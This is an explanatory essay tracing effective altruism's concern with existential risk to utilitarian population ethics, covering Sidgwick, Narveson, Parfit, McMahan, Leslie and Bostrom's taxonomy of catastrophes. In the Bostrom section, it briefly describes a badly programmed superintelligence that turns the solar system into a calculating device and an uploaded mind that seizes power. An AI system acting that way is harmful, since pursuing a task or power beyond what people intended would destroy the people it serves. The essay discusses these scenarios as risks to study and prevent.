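# Existential risk in effective altruism: its utilitarian roots and its division into AI safety, biosecurity and other fields

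## What effective altruism, utilitarianism and existential risk mean

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and doing it. The name also covers the movement of donors, researchers and charities that has grown around the project since 2011. Outsiders know the movement best for mosquito nets. GiveWell, a nonprofit that assesses how much charities achieve per dollar, estimated that preventing one death from malaria by handing out nets costs about $3,500. *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer, 2020) compares that figure with the $9.5 million at which the US government typically values a life.

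The same movement funds work to prevent human extinction. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) reports that the movement's largest aligned grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (then the Open Philanthropy Project), spent $118 million on global health and development in 2017. That year it also spent $43 million on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, $28 million on biosecurity (work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous biological events) and $9 million on other global catastrophic risks.

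Effective altruism (EA), a movement known for mosquito nets, came to fund work against extinction as well. A charity can count the children who sleep under its nets, but nobody can count the extinctions that a grant prevented. People disagree about whether utilitarian ethics led the movement to this work. Critics such as John Gray and Giles Fraser have treated EA as more or less applied utilitarianism, which would make the question easy to answer, but the movement's leaders reject that description. Much of the disagreement depends on what the words mean.

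### The definition of effective altruism

Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, chose the name on 3 December 2011. They did not agree on an official definition, and for some years people defined the term as they liked. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote that we *should* do the most good we can, which makes effective altruism a claim about everyone's duty. Others described it as a research field or a community.

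MacAskill, one of the seventeen, later led the drafting of a definition of effective altruism for the Centre, then gave a more exact, two-part version of his own. The intellectual part is using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, tentatively understanding "the good" "in impartial welfarist terms". The practical part is using those findings to try to improve the world.

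Under this definition, EA aims to do as much good as possible, but only with the resources a person has already set aside for doing good. How much to set aside is a separate question. EA follows the scientific method in a loose sense that includes theoretical models and argument as well as experiments. MacAskill's own example of something that no randomised trial could measure is the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, so extinction risk was within EA's scope from the start. EA is also defined as a project, which people can join without believing that they or anyone else are obliged to.

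In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent did not want the definition of effective altruism to include any duty of sacrifice, and 70 per cent wanted it to contain no claims at all about what people ought to do. A smaller majority, 52.5 per cent, favoured including impartiality and a focus on wellbeing, while 25 per cent were against.

MacAskill says openly that he designed his definition of effective altruism to match what effective altruists actually do and to be acceptable to people with many different moral views. The definition is therefore good evidence of what the leaders wanted EA to be, but weaker evidence of how members reasoned when choosing between causes.

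### Utilitarianism in four claims

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. MacAskill and Pummer call it a "category mistake" to identify EA with this or any other moral theory, because EA is a project, something people do, while a moral theory is an account of which acts are right. They are correct, but a project can still borrow premises from a theory, so it is more useful to identify which premises EA borrows.

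*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Chappell co-wrote, divides utilitarianism into four claims: only outcomes matter, only wellbeing counts in judging them, everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and the wellbeing of different people can be added together. Effective altruists adopt the second and third claims as working assumptions but are warier of the first and fourth.

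Philosophers call the claim about outcomes consequentialism. A consequentialist objects to breaking promises because it usually does harm, and would break one to save a life. Deontologists, who think that morality consists in following rules such as "do not lie", would say that some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome. The people who define EA lean towards the deontologists on this point. In MacAskill and Pummer's definition, an effective altruist tries to do the most good "without violating constraints", such as those against harming people, stealing or lying. They considered a simpler reply, that nobody has to be an effective altruist in every part of life, but it leaves open what a *perfect* effective altruist, who never took a break from the project, would do. Such a person might have to lie and steal.

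The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* lists consequentialism among the ideas that the Centre holds with less confidence than its core ones, and adds that effective altruists are "not exclusively concerned with outcomes". In daily life, effective altruism and utilitarianism differ less than this suggests. Almost all utilitarians also advise people to follow ordinary rules against lying and killing, because calculating case by case is slow and error-prone. The two views disagree about the rare cases in which breaking a rule would do more good.

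Welfarism is the claim that only wellbeing gives an outcome its value. People reject welfarism if they think that inequality is bad even where it harms nobody, or that a species or a painting is worth saving for its own sake. Effective altruism adopts welfarism as a working assumption. MacAskill makes the empirical bet that, as the world stands, the best ways of promoting wellbeing are broadly the best ways of doing good on other views too. If effective altruists came to doubt that, he would change the definition. For now, a person who values biodiversity for its own sake can still take part, but will have to pursue it as a separate project.

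EA and utilitarianism are most alike in their impartiality. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. Utilitarians extend this to foreigners, animals and people who will live later. MacAskill and Pummer illustrate it with three people, Anya, Basilio and Chloe, who have 1, 10 and 100 units of wellbeing. Changing which person has which amount makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Impartiality and the aim of doing the most good together lead to what effective altruists call cause neutrality, a readiness to work on any problem if that is where resources do the most good. They call a broad problem, such as global health or AI risk, a cause area. A donor who gives to cancer research because a parent died of cancer is not being cause-neutral.

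Effective altruists can differ from utilitarians in how they weigh people's wellbeing. Utilitarians hold that a given gain in wellbeing has the same value whoever gets it, while effective altruists may be prioritarians, who think a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off. The Centre for Effective Altruism asks for impartiality only with the resources that people choose to devote to altruism, so parents may still favour their own children with the rest.

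Aggregationism, the claim that wellbeing adds up, produces the strangest results. Suppose that preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Then sparing 200,001 people a mild headache does more good than saving two lives. MacAskill and Pummer, who give this example, call the view behind it highly controversial. They argue that EA needs only something weaker, that helping more people is better than helping fewer when all else is equal and that large harms to enough people can outweigh a death. Most people would accept that saving two million people from losing their legs is better than saving two from dying. Effective altruists are supposed to work out how far to go beyond that as part of the project.

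Maximising utilitarianism can demand great sacrifice, because it makes every act except the best one wrong. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of Sophie, who could save 999 people by making a great personal sacrifice, or 1,000 by making an even greater one. If she saves the 999, she acts wrongly, just as she would by saving nobody. Many utilitarians dislike that result and now prefer to rank acts from better to worse on a continuous scale. EA avoids the problem by making no claims about obligation.

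A person can therefore be an effective altruist without being a utilitarian. But a particular priority, such as preventing extinction, might still depend on utilitarian support. The definition of effective altruism leaves many questions open, so effective altruists have to draw on other views to answer them. Many lean utilitarian, including about half of those in a 2017 survey that MacAskill cites.

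### Expected value

People who work on extinction risk nearly always deal with small chances of very large effects. They compare these using expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose someone must choose between two rescues. One will certainly save 100 people. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people and otherwise saves no one.

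- The certain rescue has an expected value of 1 × 100 = 100 lives.
- The long shot has an expected value of (0.001 × 1,000,000) + (0.999 × 0) = 1,000 lives.

By this measure the long shot is ten times better, although it will fail 999 times in 1,000. The two options would be equally good if its chance of success were 1 in 10,000. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the probability, which may be somebody's considered guess when a risk has no track record.

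Using expected value means judging a decision by what the person could have known at the time. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a drug that cures one patient in a hundred and kills the rest. The patient happens to be cured, but the decision was still reckless.

The method comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, and people can use it whatever they value, whether or not they are utilitarians. The rescue calculation also assumes that saving a million lives is 10,000 times as good as saving 100. This is again aggregation, but a mild form, because it weighs deaths against other deaths rather than against headaches.

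Many people who accept expected value reasoning for ordinary gambles are reluctant to apply it when the probabilities are tiny. MacAskill and Pummer consider the objection that for any act almost sure to save thousands of lives, there may be another with a minute chance of doing so much more good that its expected value is higher. Slightly reducing the risk of extinction seems to be such an act. They answer that reasonable people disagree about how to calculate expected goodness and how to weigh possible future people, and that EA as such does not presuppose any answer. This defends the definition of EA, but a grantmaker choosing between bed nets and asteroid defence still has to take a side. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists expected value, along with consequentialism, among the ideas it is less confident about, and warns that it is hard to apply when the exact numbers aren't known.

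### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risks

Writers on the subject use three terms for the dangers themselves, and mix them up often enough to cause trouble.

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. The standard example is an asteroid large enough to wipe out intelligent life on Earth.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies the term "existential risk" to anything that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The definition says "premature" because humanity will die out eventually anyway. Its second half covers disasters that leave people alive. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance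 to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime's takeover does the worst damage because it ends humanity's chance of a good future.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would not be existential. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) reports that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a book on the subject in 2008, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic was well above that threshold, killing tens of millions of people. Yet it barely shows on a graph of world population over the century, as Bostrom points out, and it left humanity's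 long-run prospects more or less intact.

Congress has used a narrower definition since December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so the inescapable regime would not count. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves advise saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means, because everybody understands it.

The word "permanent" is a weak point in the definition of the broader term. If the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, humanity's potential is not strictly destroyed, yet it would be bizarre to say that no existential catastrophe had occurred. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves (2023) considers the alternatives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and reaches a similar conclusion.

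Both definitions need some view of what makes a future good in order to assess expected value. On the total view, which classical utilitarians accept, a population is better if it contains more total wellbeing. Adding happy lives is therefore good, and extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents all later ones. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Greaves notes that on such views it is much less clear how bad extinction would be, or whether it would be bad at all. People who doubt that extinction is a great loss may still dread a permanent dictatorship, because it would harm the people living under it.

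MacAskill deliberately leaves open how to value future lives in his definition of EA. His formal statement of impartiality applies only to comparisons between worlds that contain exactly the same individuals. A world in which humanity dies out next century and one in which it survives for another million years contain different individuals, so an effective altruist who wants to rank them needs a view about the value of future lives that the definition does not supply.

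## Human extinction in utilitarian ethics, 1874 to the 1990s

Utilitarians had a way to rank a short human future against a long one well before anyone considered the question practical. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick asked whose happiness counts in "the greatest happiness of the greatest number." He included animals and future generations. He argued that the value of people's happiness does not depend on when they live, though the effects of an act on future people are harder to predict.

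But people now alive also partly decide how many future people there will be. Malthusian economists tended to assume that a population should stop growing once growth starts to lower average happiness. Sidgwick thought that utilitarians had to disagree. On his view, known as the total view, the population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. If a country of 10 million people with an average of 10 units of happiness each grew to 15 million with an average of 8, average happiness would fall, but total happiness would rise from 100 million units to 120 million. Sidgwick granted that such exact sums look absurd next to the guesswork of real life, but he thought that utilitarians should still try to estimate the right quantity.

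On the total view, more people are better only if their lives are happy on balance, and extinction would be a gain if the average life were miserable. In a later edition Sidgwick stated his assumption that lives are happy on average, and admitted that "thoughtful persons" had denied it. His evidence was that nearly everyone treats death as one of the worst evils, as does the criminal law. This evidence is weak, since people could dread death even if their lives held more pain than pleasure.

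Sidgwick mentioned extinction in a discussion of celibacy, where he was considering Kant's principle that an act is right only if one could will everyone to act on the same rule. He wrote that if everybody refused to have children, that would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, at least on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. Individual bachelors are not considered criminals, Sidgwick explained, because they can rely on other people to keep the population up.

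Extinction therefore came in as an extreme example in an argument about something else. The example is still useful because in Sidgwick's case nobody kills anyone or dies early, so the crime consists entirely of happy lives that never begin.

### Narveson's reply

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) argued that a proper utilitarian cannot count the happiness of possible people as a reason to create them. He was answering the stock objection that utilitarians must want people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. Narveson read Bentham and Mill as holding that everyone should be as happy as possible, meaning that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This principle does not require adding people. On his reading, a utilitarian duty always arises from its effect on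 somebody's happiness, so one can always ask whose.

Narveson thought it was a mistake to argue for having a child on the ground that the child would be happy. He illustrated the mistake with a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average does go up, but no existing Fervian is any happier. Similarly, a child is not happier than before it was born, because it did not exist then. The parents may want a baby, or the baby may grow up to help other people, but those are different reasons.

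Another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, had compared a universe of one million happy beings with a universe of two million equally happy ones. He preferred the larger one, and admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who didn't. Narveson replied that there was nothing to argue about, since the size of a population is a matter of taste. He said that people have a duty to keep their promises, but no duty to make more promises so that they can keep more. The comparison holds if happiness, like promise-keeping, matters only once there is somebody to whom one owes it, which Smart would presumably have denied.

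Narveson accepted a duty *not* to have a child who would be miserable, but no duty to have a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of claims the asymmetry. He argued that people break a duty of this kind only if there is someone they have made miserable or failed to make happy. A couple who have a miserable child have made someone miserable, but if they decline to have a happy child, there is no one they have failed to make happy. Decades later, Narveson summed up his main point in the slogan that utilitarianism commits people to making people happy, but not to making happy people.

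If he was right, Sidgwick's universal refusal to have children is no crime at all, provided that the last generation doesn't mind.

### Peace, a war that kills 99 per cent, and a war that kills everyone

Nuclear weapons made the dispute practical. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts that scientists after the Second World War worried that radioactive particles could contaminate the whole planet. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which ran in *The New Yorker* in 1982, brought the subject to a wide readership. A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. He assumed a steady population of about 5 billion, lives of about 100 years and a further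 ten million years for the species, which gives 100,000 generations of 5 billion, or 500 trillion people. By that measure, he reckoned, extinction was about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. Like Sidgwick, Sagan counted people who did not yet exist, and Narveson would have asked for whose sake their existence mattered.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the argument its best-known form at the end of the book's concluding chapter. He imagined three ways that history might go:

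1. the world stays at peace;
2. nuclear war breaks out, and only one person in a hundred survives;
3. nuclear war breaks out, and nobody survives.

Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is bigger. He believed that the second was "very much greater", but he expected most people to choose the first. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984. The first step, from peace to a war that kills 99 per cent of them, adds about 4.75 billion deaths. The second, from that war to one that kills everyone, adds 48 million more. Anyone who counts only deaths will therefore think the first step 99 times as bad.

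He argues that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, everything that has happened so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history; if that whole history were a day, the part so far would last less than a second. The survivors of a war that kills 99 per cent of people can continue this history. Killing the remaining 1 per cent would therefore take away not only 48 million lives but also nearly all of civilised history.

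The argument assumes that the survivors of the smaller war would recover. If they could not rebuild, and their descendants died out within a few centuries, the two wars would be about equally bad. Parfit did not argue that the survivors would recover, and wrote only that the difference between the two wars *may* be that large.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would say that extinction vastly reduces the possible sum of happiness. (Parfit cited Sidgwick here, but wrote "the destruction of mankind" where Sidgwick had written about a refusal to have children.) The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick had called ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would mourn extinction because the highest achievements were still to come. Parfit's favourite example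 was ethics without religion. He thought many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, and that it might therefore have the most progress still to make.

This bears on whether the concern with extinction is utilitarian, because the second group reaches the same ranking without adding up anyone's wellbeing. The two groups would still disagree about some futures. A million years of contented people who discover nothing new would be worth a great deal to a classical utilitarian and much less to someone who cares about achievements. Both groups also count a loss that no particular person suffers, so neither has an answer that would satisfy Narveson.

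### The non-identity problem

Parfit's main argument against views like Narveson's concerned a catastrophe far smaller than extinction. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), he imagined a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for two centuries, and the riskier one gives people a slightly higher standard of living during that time. The community picks the riskier policy, which two centuries later causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands of people.

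The choice was not worse for the victims, because their lives were worth living and they would not otherwise have existed. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived a month later would be somebody else. A large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit reckoned that even the British miners' strike of 1974, when television closed down an hour early, changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thought it plausible that, two centuries after the choice, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the community has done nothing to regret. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

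Parfit tested how much it matters who benefits by describing two medical programmes, only one of which a health service can afford. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child, and treats it. The second tests women who are planning to conceive, and advises those with a different condition that has the same effect to wait two months until it clears. Under either programme, 1,000 more children a year are born without the handicap. The first programme benefits children who would otherwise have been born with it, whereas the second leads to different children being born. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, though he acknowledged that some people he knew did not share this intuition.

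In a later talk, Parfit applied the point to extinction. He imagined a treatment that would let people live for a thousand years but make them unable to have children. If everyone chose it, human history would end with nobody worse off. The case resembles Sidgwick's universal refusal to have children, except that people gain longer lives in return. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing would be wrong with that choice, and Parfit thought the view deeply mistaken.

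The non-identity problem refutes the strict view, but it does not prove that adding happy people is good, so the energy example does not quite establish his conclusion about the thousand-year lives. Someone can accept that, when the same number of people will exist either way, it is better if those people are better off, and still have no opinion about whether the number should be ten billion or zero.

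Parfit argued separately against a weaker person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is worse in one way if it is worse for people. He imagined three outcomes, in each of which one of three men never exists.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

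Any two of these outcomes have only one man in common. A is worse than B for Tom, B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick. The view therefore ranks the outcomes in a circle, although they are plainly equally good. A defender can reply that the ranking depends on which outcomes are available, so all three are equal when all three are possible. Parfit answered that the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on what else might have happened. That seems right about goodness but less obviously right about what someone ought to choose, so a defender might limit the view to claims about choice.

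In *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), the economist and philosopher John Broome discussed the intuition that creating people is morally neutral in itself when it doesn't benefit people already living. He examined whether any of three existing theories in welfare economics could accommodate this intuition, and described how hard it is to fit it into a coherent theory.

The asymmetry can also lead to the awkward conclusion that a world without children is better than any long future. Some people in any long future will be miserable, and their misery counts against bringing that future about, while everyone else's happiness doesn't count in its favour. Someone who believes in the asymmetry can soften this conclusion, for instance by letting the happiness of some lives offset the misery of others, but then happy lives are no longer simply neutral.

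Parfit eventually preferred to keep the language of benefits to people. He argued in the talk that being alive can be good for someone, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. Under what he called the wide principle, an outcome can be worse because it benefits people less, whoever they are. Ending human history would therefore be bad because of all the people who would have had good lives. So people who hold "person-affecting" views can disagree about extinction. The narrow versions count only losses to people who exist anyway, while Parfit's wide version comes close to the total view.

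### The repugnant conclusion

The total view gives plausible results for the energy policies and for Tom, Dick and Harry, but its conclusions are harder to accept when lives become worse and more numerous. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) compared a population like A below with one like Z. The units are only for illustration.

- In A, 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, which makes a total of 1 trillion.
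- In Z, 2 trillion people each have a wellbeing of 1, which makes a total of 2 trillion.

On the total view, Z is better than A because it contains twice as much wellbeing, even though the people in Z have lives barely worth living. They never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". However good the lives in A are, a large enough Z will be better on this view. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces the idea back through C. D. Broad and J. M. E. McTaggart to Sidgwick's multiplication.

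The obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to compare average wellbeing, which is 100 in A and 1 in Z. But the average view has odd implications for extinction. Parfit's version averages over all lives, including past ones, because otherwise it would be an improvement if everyone but the happiest died. Suppose the 100 billion people who have lived so far had an average wellbeing of 10, and all future people would have 9. Their lives would be nearly as good as those of their ancestors, but each would lower the average, so the view implies that it would be better if humanity died out now. If future people would have 11, extinction would be a limited loss, because no number of them could raise the average above 11. Even Sagan's 500 trillion future people therefore make little difference to how bad extinction would be on this view.

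Dropping the total view may not even avoid the repugnant conclusion, because of a problem that Parfit called the mere addition paradox. Suppose that another 10 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 50, are added to A on a continent that nobody else knows about. Their lives are well worth living and their existence harms no one, so it is hard to believe that the addition makes the world worse. If everyone then moves to 80, the total rises from 1.5 trillion to 1.6 trillion and the inequality disappears, which looks like an improvement. It seems to follow that 20 billion people at 80 are no worse than the original 10 billion at 100. Most people think that they are worse, so one of the three judgements has to be given up. Someone who gives up this last judgement can repeat the two steps until the population looks like Z.

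Parfit did not think the total view could be defended by pointing out that nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z. He drew a comparison with the view that only suffering matters, which implies that it would be best if all life on Earth were painlessly destroyed. A person who firmly believes that this would be a very bad outcome should reject that view, whether or not anyone could bring the outcome about. By the same standard, the repugnant conclusion counts against the total view. It counts much less against Parfit's judgement about the 100 per cent war, which people with quite different theories can share. Parfit looked for a complete theory to replace the total view, called it Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it.

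### McMahan on why there should be future generations

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), Jeff McMahan tried to explain why extinction would be so bad without waiting for Theory X. He wanted to show that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue deterrence as it then was, and his argument depended on nuclear war being a far greater evil than Soviet domination. Supporters of deterrence could reply that if it failed and humanity died out, future people would lose nothing, because they would never exist, whereas people born under Soviet rule would suffer from it.

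McMahan used the non-identity problem against them. A Soviet victory would also change who was born, so most people living under Soviet rule a few generations later would owe their existence to it and could not complain that it had made them worse off. Concern for particular future people therefore gives little reason to prevent either Soviet rule or extinction. Anyone who still thinks it important to spare future generations from tyranny must be thinking more impersonally, and from that point of view it surely matters more that future generations exist at all.

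McMahan then argued from the half of the asymmetry that almost everyone accepts, which is that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create a person whose life would be worse than no life. He thought the best explanation was the simplest, that doing so harms that person. But if being created can harm someone, being created with a good life must benefit someone. People have some moral reason to benefit others, so they have some reason to create people with good lives.

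Someone who wants to keep the asymmetry must reject a step in this argument. One could deny that there is any moral reason to benefit people, but then it would be fine to let everyone's sources of happiness dwindle even when one could prevent it without any sacrifice. A more plausible way out is the principle that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, which McMahan called the Complainant Requirement. It fits the asymmetry exactly, because the miserable child has a complaint and the child who was never conceived does not. But it also permits a policy that slightly benefits the present generation and permanently lowers the quality of life later on, for the same reason that it permits Parfit's risky energy policy. McMahan therefore rejected it. He accepted the reason to create happy people "by default", because he knew of no other way to resist it, so finding one would undermine his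 conclusion.

McMahan also saw that this reason could not fully explain why extinction would be so bad. If humanity could double the number of future people by settling a second planet, failing to do so would deny life to about as many people as extinction would, yet almost nobody thinks it nearly as bad. To explain the difference, he added two considerations that don't depend on numbers. Extinction would take much of the meaning from present lives, because people rely on their successors to carry on what they have begun, and it would end the development of human culture.

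McMahan's case against extinction is thus only partly utilitarian. He did not accept the total view, and he suggested avoiding the repugnant conclusion by treating quality and quantity of life as separate values. As the quality of life falls, ever larger increases in population are needed to make up for a further fall, and below some level no increase is enough. A world like Z could then never be better than a world like A, though extra people in Z would still have some value. He called this "only the crudest sketch", and it does not explain where the level lies or why.

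### Leslie's *The End of the World*

Parfit's comparison dealt only with how bad a nuclear war would be. McMahan also argued that deterrence had a significant chance of leading to one. John Leslie, a philosopher who had sent Parfit comments on drafts of *Reasons and Persons*, asked how likely extinction was from all causes together. In *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996), he went through the ways humanity might die out, including nuclear and biological war, disease, asteroids, environmental damage, accidents in high-energy physics and intelligent machines. He also argued against philosophers who saw no duty to keep the human race going.

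Leslie gave much of the book to the doomsday argument, which he took from the physicist Brandon Carter. It can be illustrated with an urn that contains either ten names or a thousand, including yours. The chance that your name comes out in the first three draws is 3 in 10 if there are ten names and 3 in 1,000 if there are a thousand, so drawing it that early is strong evidence that there are only ten. Leslie argued that, in the same way, people alive now should be surprised to be among the very first of all humans, as they would be if humanity went on to fill the galaxy. They should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that humanity will end soon. Philosophers still dispute whether being born is enough like having one's name drawn, and Leslie himself thought that the argument lost force if the future is not yet determined. Taking everything together, he put the chance that humanity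 would die out within five centuries at about 30 per cent.

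## Existential risk becomes a research subject, 2000 to 2009

Leslie had surveyed many ways humanity could die out, but most people who worked on such dangers knew only one of them well. Nuclear physicists campaigned against the bomb, and astronomers looked for asteroids. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, grouped all these dangers into one category and asked what they had in common. Beard and Torres date the field's start to this paper.

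Bostrom sorted bad events by how many people they affect and how badly. His own examples fill all but one of the cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | death |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential disaster |

He called a harm "terminal" if its victims die or permanently lose most of their chance of the life they wanted. A life sentence in prison would be terminal for one person. Existential risks belong in the last cell. He defined them by lost potential rather than deaths, in nearly the same words he used in 2013. A disaster could therefore qualify without killing anyone, and might not qualify even if it killed a billion people.

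Bostrom accepted this consequence, writing that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential because humanity as a whole could recover. He described the world wars, AIDS and the Black Death as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the threshold needlessly high and demoted mass violence on a planetary scale. Bostrom had already said that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. That answers a charge of callousness, but a category meant for setting priorities will still draw attention away from whatever it excludes.

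Grouping the dangers revealed some problems they share. People learned to deal with fires and epidemics by trial and error, but no one would survive human extinction to learn from it. A country that reduces the risk also protects every other country, so each has a reason to let others pay.

Bostrom also held that whether something is a risk depends on what people know at the time. He counted the first atomic test, in 1945, as the first human-made existential risk because some of the bomb's builders had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have. By the same standard, his list includes threats that nobody could show to be real, such as the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation that somebody will switch off.

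### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman". A collapsed civilisation might fail to rebuild because its predecessors had used up the easily mined coal and oil.
- In a shriek, some kind of posthuman society arrives, but it achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable. One uploaded human mind might seize power and arrange the world to suit itself.
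- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. Competition might favour beings that only work and copy themselves, and those beings might not even be conscious.

"Posthumanity" here means a society of technologically enhanced beings who live much longer than people do now and have far greater mental and physical abilities. The wish for such a future comes from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human biological limits, and three of the four classes depend on it. If the technology proved too difficult and people lived healthy, peaceful lives for ten million years without it, Bostrom would have called this a crunch, under the heading "technological arrest". The 500 trillion future people in Sagan's estimate may well have been living in a crunch of this kind. A reader who doesn't share the transhumanist hope can still accept the category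 of bangs but has to rethink the other three.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to end intelligent life. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, imagining bacteria-sized, self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in came third. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth; in his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device. An engineered virus was fifth. Asteroids came tenth and runaway global warming last. Effective altruists later put most of their money for such risks into the fourth and fifth items, and they almost dropped nanotechnology from their list.

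Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He said this was a subjective opinion, and he did not calculate it. A year later, in *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees was gloomier, giving civilisation perhaps a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres consider Rees's figure to be of little scientific value, and Bostrom's has no better foundation. But Bostrom's case did not depend much on this estimate. He argued that even a probability of about 1 per cent would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake.

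### Maxipok

Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Suppose one policy would make everybody richer and leave a 10 per cent risk of disaster, while another would leave incomes unchanged and reduce the risk to 9 per cent. Someone following maxipok would choose the second policy, however large the income gain from the first, because all okay outcomes count equally under the rule.

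He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. No act can rule out extinction, so the worst case is always that everyone is about to die. Under maximin, people should therefore enjoy the time they have left.

Bostrom said that maxipok was not an absolute principle, since people have other moral aims. But he thought that if a country refused to regulate a kind of nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, other states would have a responsibility to use force, even before that country had attacked anyone. The need to prevent the destruction of humankind would override its sovereignty. Utilitarians would agree if the facts were as he described, and so would many people who accept moral rules but allow exceptions in an emergency. The danger is that a state could use force after getting the facts wrong.

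His more practical proposal was "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to arrive before new weapons. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, and before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people deal with other risks.

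### The cost of delay

Bostrom attached numbers to the potential that humanity might lose in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He started from the fact that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. If humanity begins to settle space a century late, it loses a century of starlight and all the lives that the energy could have supported. His cautious estimate of the loss goes as follows:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ (10 trillion) stars.
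2. An average star could support perhaps 10¹⁰ (10 billion) biological humans.
3. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people at a time.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10²³ lives, or roughly 30 trillion lives a second.

His larger estimate counts minds running on computers instead of biological people. He assumed that a civilisation could use the energy of one star to perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and a century of delay would prevent 10³⁸ lives. The loss is that large only if a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one.

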